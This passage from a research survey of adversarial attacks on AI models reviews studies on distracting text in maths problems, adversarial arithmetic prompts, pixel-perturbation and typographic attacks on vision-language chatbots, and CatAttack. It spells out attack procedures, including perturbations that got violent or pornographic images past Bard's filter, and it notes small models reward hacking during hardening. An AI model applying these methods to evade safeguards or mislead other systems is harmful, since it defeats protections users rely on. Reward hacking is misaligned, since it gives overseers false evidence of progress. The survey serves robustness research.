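The 6% figure makes the effect look worse than it is, because each original problem had about 40 tested versions, and a model that made independent errors on 28% of them would almost never get all 40 right. The fall from 95% to 72.4% is a better measure, but it may slightly overstate the effect, because the team had picked problems that at least one method could already solve.

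The model solved 63.1% of problems when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, compared with 80.7% when it was unrelated. The size of the added number mattered little. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy on the altered problems from 72.4% to 77.8%. In 99.7% of cases, the correct answer appeared at least once among 20 attempts. According to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025), unnecessary sentences on the same topic also significantly lowered the accuracy of larger and more advanced models on GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark.

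### Getting a model to say that 2 + 2 = 5

*Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, published in November 2023 by Freeman, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether inserted text could make models add two small numbers incorrectly. The researchers gave models a sum such as 2 + 2, then the inserted text, then the beginning of an answer ("Thus, 2 + 2 =") to complete. They tested leading models of the time, including Google's PaLM 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and found texts that made all of them answer wrongly.

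Ideally an attacker would run the target model backwards, from the wrong answer to a text that causes it. Nobody can do that exactly with a large model. Freeman and colleagues instead asked a language model to guess such texts and threw away the guesses that failed, a method they called prompt inversion rejection sampling:

1. An attacking model receives a sum and a wrong result, and writes a passage that would lead from one to the other.
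2. The researchers insert the passage after the same sum and let the target model complete the answer.
3. If the target model gives the wrong result, they keep the passage. Otherwise they discard it and return to step 1.

This black-box attack produces ordinary English rather than nonsense like "zoning tapping fiennes". Most of the published examples are bad arguments, such as a claim that four apples and seven apples make twelve apples, or a circular proof that 9 + 5 = 18, which assumes that equation as an axiom.

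Getting a model to give a specific wrong answer to a sum was almost as easy as getting it to make any error. For some kinds of attack, every text that caused an error also made the model give the exact number the attacker wanted. Attacks usually succeeded more often when the target answer was further from the correct one, for example off by nine rather than by one, though the pattern was noisy. Larger versions of PaLM 2 did not appear more robust than smaller ones.

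Attacks written by GPT-4 were the most effective against every target model. The Claude models resisted best, and attacks that often fooled PaLM 2 and the GPT models mostly failed on them. Telling models beforehand that they were helpful assistants made most of them harder to fool and also worse at writing attacks.

The earlier experiments all leave some doubt about what caused an error. Synonyms can change the meaning of a review, Neural Programmer was a weak model to begin with, and an extra fact can make a multi-step problem harder. These doubts don't apply to 2 + 2, because the correct answer is certain and leading models of 2023 could add one-digit numbers. If such a model answers 5 after reading an inserted passage, the passage is the cause.

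One possible exception is a passage that announces a different number system, which could change the correct answer. In base 3, for example, 2 + 2 is written 11. Some of the attacks mention another base, but the published ones get the arithmetic wrong. One gives 9 + 2 as 19 in base 16, where the sum is written B, and another gives 5 + 3 as 14 in base 13, where it is still 8.

### Training and revision as defences

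Freeman and colleagues then tried to make a version of PaLM 2 more resistant to attacks using reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a reward. They inserted successful attacks into sums and gave a reward of 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output and 0 otherwise. Smaller models exploited this rule by writing long strings of numbers mixed with gibberish. After about 1,000 updates, the version the team used for most experiments gave only the correct answer in the vast majority of cases.

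Hardening also gave some protection against attacks that were not in the training data. In one test the researchers repeated a false statement, "Z = 10", before asking for 2 + 2. The original model switched to the wrong answer almost at once, while the hardened model did so only when the prompt contained thousands of copies. The researchers also wrote five attacks by hand, including a faulty algebraic proof and a fake printout from a calculating program. All five nearly always worked on the original model. Hardening made four of them less effective, but not the fifth, a pseudo-philosophical argument that a number can stand for anything.

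Small changes in wording could undo the protection. Ending the prompt with "Thus, Z =" instead of "Thus, 2 + 2 =" made some attacks succeed against the hardened model and others fail, with no clear pattern. Jia and Liang saw something similar when they moved the distracting sentence, although the hardened PaLM 2 generalised better than their reading model. Training on 30,000 attacks of the same kind gave about the same result as training on 500.

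Hardening the model also had side effects. After about 1,000 training steps, it became much worse at copying short strings from its prompt. Most other abilities the team tested declined slightly or stayed level, but scores fell sharply on two tasks, including guessing films from emoji. The model solved ordinary word problems as well as before, so it could still add.

The second defence left the target model unchanged. A separate model received the question, the first answer and a short list of rules, which included ignoring confusing details and trusting what it already knew when the text contradicted it. It then rewrote the answer if necessary. This brought the unhardened model almost up to the level of the hardened one, but required extra computation for every question. The reviser was the largest PaLM 2 model and corrected a smaller one, so the result doesn't show that a model can reliably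 correct itself. The same revision step made the hardened model's results worse, which the team could not explain.

### Whether the model was only agreeing

Perhaps the models could still do the sum but deferred to someone who sounded sure, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Freeman and colleagues expected that reducing sycophancy would also block some of their attacks, and they note that a bare assertion that 2 + 2 = 5 can be enough to steer a model. The wrong answers also fit this explanation, because the models usually gave the number that the passage argued for, whereas a confused model should give scattered wrong answers.

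Other results are harder to explain as polite deference. Larger errors tended to succeed more often than smaller ones, though someone deferring out of politeness would presumably let a small mistake pass more readily. Changing the last few characters of the prompt could also decide whether an attack worked, even though the supposed speaker was just as confident as before.

A simpler possibility is that the model was continuing a document. Language models learn to predict what comes next in a text, and after "The answer is 5. Thus, 2 + 2 =" the most likely next character may well be 5, even if the model can add correctly. The prompts also left no room for working before the answer. The side effects of hardening fit this explanation too. The trained model became worse at copying both true and false equations, as if it had partly learned to rely less on its prompt. A cleaner test would compare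 error rates when the same wrong sum appears as a user's firm opinion and when it appears as a stray line that nobody asserts.

Neither agreement nor copying explains the errors that irrelevant text causes. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that putting irrelevant or even random text before a factual question slightly lowered the score of the correct answer in all but one of the models tested. In one of the problems from Shi and colleagues, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. After they added a sentence about how often her neighbour buys shampoo, code-davinci-002's step-by-step solution left out the fact that a bar lasts two months and gave $96. That figure appears nowhere in the problem, so the model could not have copied it or agreed with someone who suggested it.

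## 2021 to 2025: altered images reach chat models

Misleading text in a photograph can also make a model misread the image. In March 2021 OpenAI reported that a handwritten label on an object could often fool CLIP, without any computed perturbation. In the best-known example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod when a piece of paper reading "iPod" was stuck to it. OpenAI named this a typographic attack and pointed out that it needs "no more technology than pen and paper".

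### Written labels

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) traces the error to units inside CLIP that respond to the same concept in several forms. One unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so writing "$$$" on a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

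Goh and colleagues pasted a word in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how often the text would mislead CLIP. Adding "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and adding "meow" made it choose "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time and changed about 7% of the pixels. The team had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary label would probably do worse.

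It is debatable whether CLIP misperceived the apple. It had to choose one label from a list that had no entry for an apple with a note on it. As with the toaster patch of 2017, something in the picture did point to the chosen answer. A few days later, Fort argued in *Pixels still beat text* that such a sticker should not count as a traditional adversarial attack. He also showed that traditional attacks worked on CLIP. Pasting the correct class name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but tiny computed changes to the pixels could still easily switch its answer to another class.

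A chat model can mention both the apple and the note, which CLIP could not do. Misleading labels still cause errors, though. Westerhoff and Hufe tested vision-language models on SCAM, a set of 1,162 real photographs containing misleading words, and found that the words significantly reduced performance. (A picture containing a written command, as opposed to a false label, is a case of prompt injection.)

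### Why adding vision made chat models easier to attack

A model that accepts images takes in hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and each value, unlike a word, can change by a small amount. Attackers can therefore reuse FGSM and PGD on the vision encoder.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) note that misleading a model through text may take a person a lot of trial and error, while a program can alter a picture automatically. They conclude that a system's robustness depends heavily on its most vulnerable type of input. They ran black-box attacks on open models because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4's image input.

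### Matching another picture's embedding

Zhao and colleagues wanted a model to describe a picture the attacker had chosen instead of the one it received. Their transfer attack works like this:

1. Choose the description the model should give, and find or generate a picture that fits it.
2. Compute that picture's embedding with a public encoder such as CLIP.
3. Change the source picture with PGD, within the budget, until its embedding is as close as possible to the target picture's.
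4. Give the altered picture to a different model and ask what it shows.

If x is the source picture, z the target picture and φ the public encoder, step 3 looks for the perturbation d that achieves

maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of cos( φ(x + d), φ(z) )

where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|) is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula does not involve the model under attack at all. The attack relies on that model's own encoder being similar enough to the public one that it, too, gives the altered picture an embedding like the target's.

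In one example, Zhao and colleagues altered a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado to make models read it as a sketch of a Porsche. BLIP-2, an open vision-language model, described the altered picture as a pencil drawing of a sports car. Another model, MiniGPT-4, kept giving wrong answers when the researchers asked follow-up questions about an altered picture.

CLIP embeds text as well as images, so an attacker could match the altered picture's embedding to that of the description instead of a target picture. On one CLIP encoder, this raised the similarity between the altered picture and the description to 0.570. A picture generated from the description scored only 0.313, and a picture altered to match that generated picture scored 0.302. But on all six of the other models, matching the description worked less well than matching the generated picture. The search had probably exploited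 quirks of that one encoder, because 0.570 is far above the generated picture's own score. Zhao and colleagues also suspect overfitting.

The researchers report a "high success rate", but they measured how similar the model's answer was to the target description. Answers about unaltered, unrelated pictures already averaged between 0.39 and 0.46. The transfer attack barely raised LLaVA's average, from 0.388 to 0.400, but raised MiniGPT-4's from 0.417 to 0.522. The researchers then added a second stage, in which they sent the model many slightly different versions of the picture and used the answers to estimate a gradient. This raised the averages to 0.542 for LLaVA and 0.614 for MiniGPT-4, so most of the effect on LLaVA came from the repeated queries.

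### Making an open model write a chosen sentence

With access to a model's internals, an attacker can choose the exact words of the answer. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, did this with OpenFlamingo, an open model that combines a CLIP encoder with a language model. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the target sentence, their attack makes this sum as large as possible:

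sum over l of log p( wₗ | the earlier words, the prompt, x + d )

The gradient of this sum runs back through the language model and the encoder to the pixels. Schlarmann and Hein were concerned about ordinary users who come across a picture someone else has altered, so they allowed only changes those users would be unlikely to notice, with limits of 1/255 and 4/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole target sentence appeared in the output.

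At a budget of 1/255, OpenFlamingo output "Please reset your password" for 51.7% of the pictures, and at 4/255 for all of them. It output a longer sentence, a false report about a vaccine, 4% of the time at 1/255 and 83.8% at 4/255. The attacks also needed a lot of computation. In a separate test at 1/255, the success rate rose from 0% after 10 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

Making the captions wrong in any way was much easier. After an untargeted attack, OpenFlamingo captioned a photograph of a banana drink "A pug in an onion." Schlarmann and Hein scored captions by their overlap with captions written by people. OpenFlamingo averaged 84.0 on unaltered photographs, 9.6 after an untargeted attack at 1/255, and 1.7 after one at 4/255. Human captions randomly assigned to the wrong photographs score about 3, so at 4/255 the model did worse than random captions.

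### Google's Bard and three other chatbots

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tested commercial chatbots. They took 100 photographs, altered them with a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them. The attack had no target picture. It pushed the embedding away from its starting point by making this sum over several public encoders as large as possible:

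sum over k of ‖φₖ(x + d) − φₖ(x)‖²

Bard described an altered image of a stone castle as two men, and one of a panda's face as a woman's face. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, so they excluded errors that affected only colour, number or background.

They computed the 100 altered pictures once, for Bard, and then gave the same files to three other chatbots:

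| Chatbot, 2023 | Main object wrong, altered pictures | Refused, altered pictures | Main object wrong, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Bing Chat described 26 of the 100 pictures incorrectly, but that figure understates how often its descriptions were wrong, because it rejected 30 pictures after detecting noise in them. Its error rate on the remaining 70 was 37%. GPT-4V rejected none and often gave a vague description instead, which Dong and colleagues say raised its error rate. Users may well prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, but the refusals also show that the changes were large enough for a chatbot to notice.

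Attacks fooled Bard more often when they were computed on several surrogate encoders. In a test on 20 photographs, attacks computed on one encoder succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, those computed on two succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, and those computed on all three succeeded 20% of the time. Each photograph accounts for 5 percentage points, so only the overall trend is informative. This trend fits the reasoning behind the ensemble attacks of 2016.

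Dong and colleagues also tried computing the attack on complete open chat models, aiming to make them output a particular sentence, as Schlarmann and Hein had done. The resulting images fooled Bard only 10% of the time. The team suggests that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so an attack on the encoder alone transfers better.

Bard also had filters that rejected faces and violent or pornographic pictures. The same encoder attack got 36 of 100 violent or pornographic pictures through. The face filter was harder to evade, and with pixel changes of up to 16/255, only 4% or 8% of altered portraits got through, depending on the photo collection.

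### M-Attack and the use of random crops

By early 2025 the older attacks worked poorly on the leading models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The Bard team's method, run as a targeted attack, succeeded 9% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues' method succeeded 2% of the time. The failed perturbations looked like evenly spread noise with no recognisable detail. Some models seemed to detect that something was wrong with a picture and described it with words like "blurry" or "abstract", but they did not see the target in it.

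Their own method, M-Attack, keeps the goal of matching a target picture's embedding but compares only part of the source picture at a time. At each step, the program cuts a random region out of the altered picture, enlarges it to full size and moves its embedding towards that of the target picture or of a region cut from it. It averages the result over three CLIP encoders. In the notation used above, it maximises

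average over encoders k and random crops c, c′ of cos( φₖ(c(x + d)), φₖ(c′(z)) )

where c cuts a region from the altered picture and c′ cuts one from the target.

An attack on the whole picture can succeed through one arrangement of thousands of tiny changes, which may work only on the encoder the attacker used. With random crops, the perturbation has to work for many regions, each shifted and enlarged differently, so it is more likely to contain recognisable pieces of the target, such as part of an animal's outline. Neighbouring crops overlap, so the changes made for one crop reinforce those made for the next.

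Li and colleagues' experiments support this account. Matching whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the commercial models. Random rotations and shifts, which also change the part of the picture the encoder receives, worked fairly well, while random colour changes did little. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues had also found that the attack with the highest similarity on the surrogate transferred worst.

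Of the three encoders, those that divide a picture into small patches produced fine detail, and the one with larger patches preserved the overall structure. Using only one encoder lowered the success rate by about 40%.

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with a budget of 16/255. It succeeded 95% of the time on both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and 94% on o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The rate was 78% on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

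Reasoning models did no better than comparable non-reasoning models. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason only in text and probably use the same vision components as the non-reasoning versions.

The low rate on Claude could mean that Claude's encoder was more robust or that it had less in common with the three surrogates. The choice of surrogates mattered, because leaving out the encoder with large patches cut the rate on Claude from 26% to 3% in one comparison, but only from 95% to 91% on GPT-4o. A failed transfer attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed white-box attack.

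### How researchers decide that an attack succeeded

Dong and colleagues checked whether the main object was wrong, which is an untargeted test. Li and colleagues used a language model as a judge to test whether a targeted attack had worked:

1. The chat model under attack describes the altered picture.
2. The same chat model describes the target picture.
3. The judge rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1.
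4. The attack counts as a success if the rating is above 0.3.

The threshold of 0.3 is low. The judge's instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", and reserve 0.7 and above for descriptions of the same subject with the same core meaning. For a larger test on 1,000 photographs, Li and colleagues reported success rates at several thresholds:

| A rating must be above | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
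|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

About 29% of the attacks on GPT-4o that passed at a threshold of 0.3 were rated too low to pass at 0.5. The success rates at 0.4 and 0.5 were identical, as were those at 0.6 and 0.7, so the judge apparently used only a few different ratings. A small change in the threshold can therefore change the success rate a lot or not at all. The rate on GPT-4o was 8 points lower than in the test on 100 photographs.

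The judge is also instructed not to lower the rating much if one description contains extra information, so a chat model that described both the real subject and the target could count as fooled. In Dong and colleagues' test, it would count as fooled only if it got the main object wrong. This difference alone means the two studies' rates are not comparable, and the studies also used different models and attacks.

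Unrelated descriptions rarely pass the low threshold by accident, since Zhao and colleagues' older attack scored no more than 2% on any of the three models under the same judge and threshold. Li and colleagues also counted how many hand-written keywords for the target appeared in the description of the altered picture. For a picture of a child eating cake, the keywords might be "kid", "eating" and "cake". M-Attack usually made GPT-4o describe something from the target picture, but rarely the whole scene. On GPT-4o, 82% of the attacks produced a description with at least a quarter of the keywords, 54% produced one with more than half, and 13% produced one with all of them.

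### How visible the changes are

The attacks behind the main results on commercial chat models could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps, compared with about one for the 2014 panda image. Changes of 8 to 16 steps can be visible. M-Attack changed pixel values by nearly 8 steps on average, and Dong and colleagues' method changed them by about 15 in Li and colleagues' tests.

Li and colleagues also ran M-Attack with smaller budgets on the 100 photographs:

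| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Halving the budget left GPT-4o almost as easy to fool but cut the attack's success rate on Claude by more than 80%. Schlarmann and Hein's one-step changes were close in size to those in the panda image, but the two researchers attacked an open model with full access to its parameters. Their result shows that chat models can fail on changes nobody would see, but not that an outsider could find such changes for a closed model.

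*Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hoscilowicz and Janicki, 2026) cites *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) as evidence that adversarial examples can affect proprietary systems such as GPT-4. It also lists the 2025 paper among several studies in which simple attacks transferred poorly when the budget was very small.

### Pictures meant to confuse

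Hoscilowicz and Janicki's own attack, from late 2025, does not aim for a particular wrong description. It tries to make the model so uncertain about its next word that its answer becomes incoherent or confidently wrong. They measured the uncertainty by entropy:

H = − sum over v of p(v) × log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v as its next token, and the sum covers the 50 most likely tokens. If the model is certain of one token, H is 0. If all 50 are equally likely, H is log 50, or about 3.9. The attack uses PGD to find the perturbation that makes H as high as possible, averaged over several open models.

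The attack started from a screenshot of the BBC's home page. When it could change every pixel without limit, the best setting raised entropy on the four open models used to compute the attack to about five times the level for an unaltered or randomly noisy screenshot. When each pixel value could change by at most about 2.5 steps, the best setting raised entropy to 2.3 times that level. On other open models, the best results were 1.65 times with no limit and 1.13 times with the limit.

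Altered images produced five kinds of failure. A model might say that it could not see the image, describe its general subject wrongly or uninformatively, switch to another language, describe objects that were not there, or repeat itself until the text made no sense. Entropy was usually highest when the model repeated itself. Confident descriptions of absent objects raised entropy less, so maximising entropy is an indirect way to produce them.

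Several commercial models also failed, but only on pictures altered without limit. GPT-5.1 described one as a dramatic moment from a football match, and o3 described one as an educational display about a "cell factory". GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro also invented content. Gemini 3.0 described the picture as looking like corrupted static, and Grok 4 treated it as a jailbreak attempt and refused to help. When the changes were kept small, every commercial model tested described the web page correctly.

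The unlimited version only partly fits the usual definition of an adversarial example, because a person might not recognise the BBC's home page under so much noise either. But a person would see noise, as Gemini 3.0 did, rather than a football match. Hoscilowicz and Janicki also argue that visible changes are acceptable for their intended use, which is to let website owners stop AI agents from using their pages. For this they tried a square of noise covering about 8% of the screenshot, which nearly doubled the entropy on the open models used to compute the noise.

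## 2025 to 2026: wrong maths answers from reasoning models

The attacks that made 2023 models answer 2 + 2 = 5 left them no room to work through the problem before answering. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first and can check them, so they have a chance to detect that an inserted passage is false or irrelevant. In January 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a test of how much this helps.

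### Sums next to text the model should ignore

Zaremba and colleagues gave two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, additions, multiplications and problems from MATH, a public collection of harder maths questions. Each prompt began with an instruction to ignore everything between two tags. Then came the tagged passage, in which the attacker could write anything except the closing tag, and after it the problem. The attacker had one of three goals, shown here for problems of the kind the researchers used:

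| Problem | Correct answer | Goal: 42 | Goal: correct answer plus 1 | Goal: 7 times the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 + 98 | 172 | 42 | 173 | 1,204 |
| 72 × 77 | 5,544 | 42 | 5,545 | 38,808 |
| √(30 × 21 × 70) | 210 | 42 | 211 | 1,470 |

Either of the last two goals requires the model to solve the problem and then change the correct result, so distracting it from the problem is not enough.

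The numbers have two digits in the paper's text and printed examples but four in its chart captions. This discrepancy matters most for multiplication, which is much harder with four digits, because the researchers found in one of their attacks that the models resisted least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

One attack filled the tagged passage with dozens of solved problems that all ended in the kind of answer the attacker wanted. In another, a second model wrote the passage, was given the target's response, and tried again up to 25 times. Its successful attempts included a fake error message saying that all answers were temporarily set to 42, and a plain list of the numbers from 1 to 41. Many of these passages are commands, so the experiment overlaps with prompt injection, though the result is a wrong maths answer.

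Attacks with more text succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of text, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers only raised the reasoning effort, as a user might for any hard question, and had not trained the models against these attacks. Adversarial training requires guessing what attackers will do and usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, whereas longer reasoning tends to improve accuracy.

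A printed example shows how the extra steps can help. The question was 66 × 53, and the tagged passage held 22 solved problems, all with the answer 42. In its working, the model noted the pattern and considered answering 42, but rejected it after returning to the instruction to ignore the tagged text.

The success rate sometimes rose before it fell. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at very low reasoning effort, worked better with somewhat more, and then became less successful as effort increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think a model that does almost no reasoning can't do the extra multiplication the attacker wants. A little reasoning lets the model follow the bad instruction before it has enough to reject it.

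One exception was a "think less" prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made the other attacks work much better. The prompt had less effect on o1-preview. A developer could at least detect this attack, since unusually short reasoning is easy to flag.

At all but the lowest effort setting, the attack also succeeded more often on the 5% of attempts with the longest reasoning than on attempts of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and describe the model as stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison doesn't show that the length caused the errors, since a confusing passage could make the reasoning both longer and worse.

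The last exception is the attack on embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Without a length limit, the optimised embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary ones, and the attack needed only a handful of them to succeed almost every time. When the team limited them to ordinary length, longer reasoning helped again, but with enough embeddings the attack still succeeded at every effort level tested.

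In all of these cases, the model had a clear rule about which text to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues state that longer reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has but doesn't supply a missing one. A student who pastes in a maths problem with a stray sentence at the end gives the model no such rule.

### The same models with altered pictures

The team also tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using the photographs that Dong and colleagues had altered to fool Bard in 2023. The prompt listed the possible labels, and any wrong label counted as a success for the attack. Accuracy rose with reasoning effort, but it also rose on the unaltered photographs, so part of the gain probably came from better labelling in general.

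Extra effort helped o1 only a little. According to McDonald and colleagues, the altered pictures fooled it 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time at the highest effort shown. The pictures were more than a year old and made for a different chatbot, so a new attack aimed at o1 might well have done better. By comparison, the success rate of the text attacks on sums had fallen almost to zero.

### A sentence about cats

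CatAttack, a method from Rajeev and colleagues, adds a short sentence to a maths problem. It uses no tags or commands and doesn't tell the model to ignore the sentence. The best-known example is "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the team searched on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without long reasoning. For each problem, GPT-4o proposed an addition, V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model compared V3's answer with the correct one. GPT-4o then revised its addition, up to 20 times. Of the 2,000 starting problems, the team set aside 382 that V3 got wrong without any addition. For 574 of the other 1,618, the search found an addition that made V3 answer incorrectly.

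When the team gave those 574 altered problems to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the same company, R1 got 114 wrong. People checked those 114 by hand and found that the automated attacker had changed the meaning of 40% of them. In about 80% of the rest, R1's answer really was wrong. That leaves roughly 55 genuine errors, or about 3% of the problems the search began with.

From these cases, the team picked three sentences that could follow any problem and tested them on 225 new problems. The first version of the paper reports how many times more often each model made mistakes than it did by chance. The table relies on the assumption that the paper numbers the sentences in the order it introduces them.

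| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save 20% of your earnings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

By these figures, the cat sentence had no effect on R1, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error. A suggested number reduced R1's accuracy the most, while the savings advice had the largest effect on the smaller model.

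### What "300%" means here

R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, or three more wrong answers per hundred problems. The new rate is 300% of the old one, an increase of 200%. An increase of 300% would have brought it to 6%. The abstract gives the increase as more than 300%, and heise online's *Cats irritate reasoning models* also reported a probability of error "more than 300 percent higher".

The 4.5% also counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so R1 had three chances to fail. Suppose that R1 gets 1.5% of problems wrong on a single ordinary run and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in three runs with no added sentence is then

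1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

The same calculation for the smaller model gives 8.2%, and the paper reports 8.0%. Trying three times could therefore account for almost all of the combined figures. This criticism may be too harsh, because errors tend to cluster on the same hard problems, which would lower the chance figure. The baseline may also already allow for repeated attempts, since the paper describes it only as the rate of random errors over ten runs. The results for single sentences avoid the problem and are better evidence, but they are smaller, and an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four wrong answers.

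### Checking the examples

The paper's example for the cat sentence is a coin problem. Someone flips a fair coin 12 times, the first two flips are heads, and the question is how likely it is that there are at least 10 heads in all. The other ten flips must then contain at least eight heads. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight, 10 ways to get nine and one way to get ten, so the probability is

(45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 56 / 1,024 = 7/128

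With the cat sentence added, the model answered 7/32, exactly four times the correct answer. It may have divided by 1/4, the chance of two heads in the first two flips, even though the calculation had already taken those flips as given. People make that mistake too, and it is unrelated to the content of the cat sentence.

The example for the savings advice is less convincing. Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and earns the money back in 10 months. She needs a profit of $2,500 a month, so her revenue is $4,000. After the advice to save at least 20% of earnings, the model answered $4,625. That is exactly right if Kim puts 20% of her profit aside and only the rest counts towards the $25,000:

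0.8 × (4,625 − 1,500) = 2,500

The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem. Most people would probably ignore it, but this reading isn't absurd in a question about a shop's earnings. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) defines a distractor as irrelevant information that preserves the quantities and relations needed for the solution, and it's doubtful whether the savings advice preserves them.

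The third example appears to be a misprint. Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's weight. Three times Jim's weight is therefore three quarters of Bob's, so Bob weighs 160 pounds and Jim 40. The first version of the paper shows the answer changing from 171.43 to 160 after a question about whether it might be around 175, which would mean the attack corrected a wrong answer. The two numbers may be in the wrong order, since 171.43 is closer to 175.

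A geometry problem in the paper's appendix shows more clearly how a suggested number can lead a model to a wrong answer. The correct length was 61, and R1 found it in 2,346 tokens. With the same question about 175 added, R1 wrote 16,420 tokens, misapplied a theorem about circles and arrived at 94, which led to contradictions. It then wrote that "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175" and answered 175. R1 used the hint only after its own solution had failed, so such hints may do the most harm on problems that are hard for the model.

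Another example in the appendix has no such hint, since neither savings nor 20% appears in R1's printed solution. R1 had to find the values of k for which a function both rises and falls on an interval that depends on k. It originally took into account that the function is defined only for positive numbers. With the savings advice added, it wrote about twice as much text, dropped that condition and got too wide a range for k.

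### Longer answers

Even when the answer stayed correct, the added sentences often made it longer. The first version of the paper gives these shares for four models:

| Model | More than 1.5 times the original length | More than twice | More than four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |

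Customers usually pay by the token, so longer answers cost them more even when the answers are correct. But a reasoning model's answers vary in length from one run to the next, and some would have exceeded these limits without the added sentence.

### The later version of CatAttack

The researchers presented a revised paper at a conference on language models later in 2025. Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* reports that the revised paper used 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and more models, including Llama-3.1, Mistral and Phi-4. Some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. This figure has the same weakness as the earlier one, because it depends on how rare errors were to begin with. A 700% increase could take a model's error rate from 0.1% to 0.8%, or from 5% to 40%.

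The revised study also tested defences. Telling the models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors without removing them, which fits OpenAI's results with a clear rule. Training on problems with added sentences made some models more robust, but sentences not used in the training still caused errors. Jia and Liang found the same weakness in a reading model in 2017.

A number that seems to belong in a problem distracts models more than a stray fact about cats. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to maths problems and found that the most damaging ones gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the question. These caused error rates of 46% to 94%, depending on the type of model. On one set of problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small model prompted to work step by step, fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained for reasoning did much better, but they still lost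 14 to 20 percentage points and used about five times as many tokens.

These losses are far larger than those the cat sentence caused. They match Shi and colleagues' 2023 finding that a sentence on the same topic did more harm than an unrelated one. The best model in the study, Qwen 3-8B, averaged 71.4%, though it was still a small model.

### When the reasoning is visible

OpenAI's result rests on the assumption that only the final answer counts. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They tested 12 open reasoning models on prompt injection, attempts to extract secrets from a prompt, and harmful requests, but not on arithmetic. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut it off at a fixed number of tokens and asked for the answer, or added "Wait" when a model stopped too early.

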